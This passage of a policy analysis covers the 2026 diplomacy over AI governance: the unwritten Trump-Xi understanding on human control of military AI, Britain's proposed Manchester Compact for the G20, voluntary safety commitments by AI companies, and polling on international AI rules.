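VOA reported that the understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans in charge of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

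If both governments meant it, the understanding would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. It also covers military AI, which Trager's certification plan left out. But a promise about armed forces is harder to verify than to make. A rival cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking, and an army could remove the approval step from the software during a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine unless clear rules reserved particular decisions for people.

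### How to read the American and Chinese positions

Trump's statements seem less contradictory if he mainly objects to rules made by a large group of countries. He rejected a global scheme at the UN and again in Shenzhen, but accepted a channel and then guardrails that he would settle with Xi alone. This arrangement is similar to the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, but Trump has promised far less than a halt. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

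His other policies point towards competition. He said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and his administration has moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. He also said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres outside the United States. If he carried this out, inspectors would have fewer countries to visit, but more of the most important sites would be in the United States, which refuses international oversight.

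China has consistently spoken more favorably of controls. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted them. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. But China did not sign the leaders' statement, and The Tribune judged that Beijing was taking the high ground in its rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability".

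A country that is behind has less to lose from restraint. If both sides stopped tomorrow, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, while China would avoid falling further behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, suspects China is more interested in the most advanced AI than it claims. He said its leading laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Others, including Sullivan, believe China does care more about using AI across its economy than about reaching human-level systems first.

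Both explanations fit Xi's speeches. China could provide better evidence by requiring its companies to report incidents and passing the reports to Washington, or by letting foreigners check the monitoring in one of its data centres. The United States has not offered these things either, so China's willingness has not been seriously tested.

### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Burnham promised the UN General Assembly in September that he would make AI central to the presidency and seek common global principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported.

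Andy Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants a "Manchester Compact" ready for the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027. The compact would rest on four safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*: people would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well developers manage the risks, and the public would share the benefits. The UK AI Security Institute planned to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

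The United States and China are absent from the leaders' statement, but both belong to the G20. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, said few people knew what form the compact would take. Burnham has said he will present his ideas in Miami, but Politico expected him to avoid any substantive step there and begin private talks. British officials were also considering a "coalition of the willing", which could start without the United States and China. Such a group could agree on stricter duties, but it would leave out the two countries whose companies lead in AI.

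Burnham's government has also put the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. This avoids burdening British companies with rules that companies elsewhere don't face, but it means Britain is asking other governments to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home. A national law would help prepare for a plan like Trager's even if the G20 talks failed.

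The timetable is slow for AI, because better algorithms could weaken a training threshold proposed in Miami well before leaders adopted it in Manchester.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI should do or be used for, with strong enforcement. A compact signed in Manchester would miss that deadline by 11 months. The unwritten military understanding is closest in subject to what the call demanded, since it would put some decisions off limits to AI, but it has no enforcement.

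### Companies and the public

AI companies asked for more oversight during much of the autumn. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should slow down work on frontier models. In a second essay in November he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways of managing the pace of development. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also briefed the UN Security Council, asking for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

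Unlike the drug companies that lobbied against inspections for biological weapons, several of the largest AI companies now say publicly that they want outside checks. The US government still rejected a global scheme, so industry opposition cannot have been the only obstacle.

Each company would also benefit if its competitors slowed down, and Amodei supports tighter export controls that would hold back Chinese developers. One measure he favours has drawn opposition in the Netherlands because of its effect on ASML, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Executives have most readily supported commitments that leave their companies free to decide what to do. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles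 ask developers and the businesses that use AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but their backers did not design them as a basis for regulation.

A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies has more definite terms. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (Elon Musk's AI company) promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security, all by 31 December 2026. They aim to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these dates, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no foreign government takes part.

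Public support for international rules was already high before the incidents of 2026. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025, and 76% expected international laws and regulation for AI. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults that year, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

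People give up nothing by answering this way, and the pollsters did not ask them whether foreign inspectors should enter laboratories in their own country. It is also unclear whom people would trust to make the rules. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two governments with the most control over frontier AI.

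### Whether policy changed or mainly language

Sorting the steps of 2026 by scope, membership and depth shows how little depth governments had accepted.

| Step | Who takes part | Kind of extension | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call for an institution | 20 countries and the European Commission's president | Would add depth if states created it | Nothing yet |
| Incident channel | United States, China | A little depth, as a promise to warn | Little until the two define an incident |
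| Super Intelligence Dialogue | United States, China | Scope of discussion only | Whether meetings take place |
| Military understanding | United States, China | Wider scope, beyond nuclear weapons | Nothing, since it is unwritten |
| White House accord | United States, six companies | None; it is national | Whether companies meet the dates |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, if they agree | Would widen membership | Nothing yet |

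Some governments did change policy. The American administration had shown no interest in talking to China about AI, but within about five months of the Mythos alarm it had held talks and agreed to an incident channel. Burnham created and chairs a cabinet committee on AI, and he offered companies his security institute's help in testing their models. These steps are small, but they take officials' time and would be useful to a later regime.

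The summer incidents probably contributed less than their publicity suggests. Officials were already exploring the channel in May, and the idea was three years old. The break-ins gave the signatories of the leaders' statement a concrete example and may have hurried the September agreement. But the sharpest reversal came before the July break-in, after the debut of a model with a frightening ability. This loosely fits the experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which precise information about the danger helped groups cooperate.

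Most of the other change was in what leaders said. Xi, Burnham and the 20 countries' leaders all say that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent says the same of military decisions. They can agree on the phrase because none of them has had to say which model would violate it or who would decide. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of Chernobyl, whereas the United States and China had a channel with no published threshold five months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-in had hurt far fewer people, and there were no expert guidelines like the IAEA's ready to turn into a treaty.

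Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. Without settling their argument over regulation, they could make the channel more useful there by agreeing which incidents each government must report and how soon it must give the first warning. Both governments would then have to collect reports from their own companies, including ones the companies would rather keep secret.
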